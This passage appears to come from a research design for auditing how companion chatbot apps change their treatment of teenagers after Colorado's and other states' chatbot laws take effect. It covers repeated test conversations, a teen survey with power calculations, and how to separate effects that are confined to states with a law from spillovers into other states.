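Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so each test needs repeating, say five times. That makes 20 × 2 × 7 × 5 = 1,400 conversations per round. Two rounds in December would show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Testers can use a VPN for most of this, but some apps may locate users by phone or billing address, so people in each state should run a sample of the tests. Researchers should also publish how they will score conversations before 1 January.

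Surveying teenagers is harder because researchers need parents' consent and an ethics review. They probably can't get these by the end of the month, so they would have to add questions to a survey that is already running. The questions should cover every app a teenager uses, VPNs and false birthdays, and should record where the teenager lives. If 30% of teenagers use companion chatbots, surveying 1,500 in Colorado and 1,500 in the states without a law, before and after the start date, would give an estimate of the change in Colorado relative to the other states with a standard error of about 2.4 points. A relative fall of 3 points would be indistinguishable from no change. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 8,400 teenagers in each group, both before and after. The main outcome should therefore be what the apps do, with teenagers' use as a second outcome that may be uninformative.

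Testers would repeat the conversations in mid-January, in April and at the end of 2027. The researchers would then sort the apps by what had changed, and weight them by teenagers' use. What they do next depends on the result:

| Where most of the apps that changed did so | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Only in states with a chatbot law | Compare teenagers' use between states, with *s* near 0 |
| Everywhere, for some of them | Make the same comparison and report a range using the measured *s* |
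| Everywhere, for nearly all of them | Don't compare states; compare each app before and after its own change |

An app that changes in all seven states in January may be responding to Connecticut's law and not to Colorado's, so the measured spillover is the combined effect of both laws. Operators that changed their apps in 2025 in response to California's and New York's laws will appear to have done nothing. Saved copies of their terms and help pages can show when they made those earlier changes, which the study should count as spillovers from the older laws.

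If a court suspends the Colorado law or Congress overrides it, the testers should run another round within a week and one more a few months later, because an operator may take a while to get around to removing its protections.
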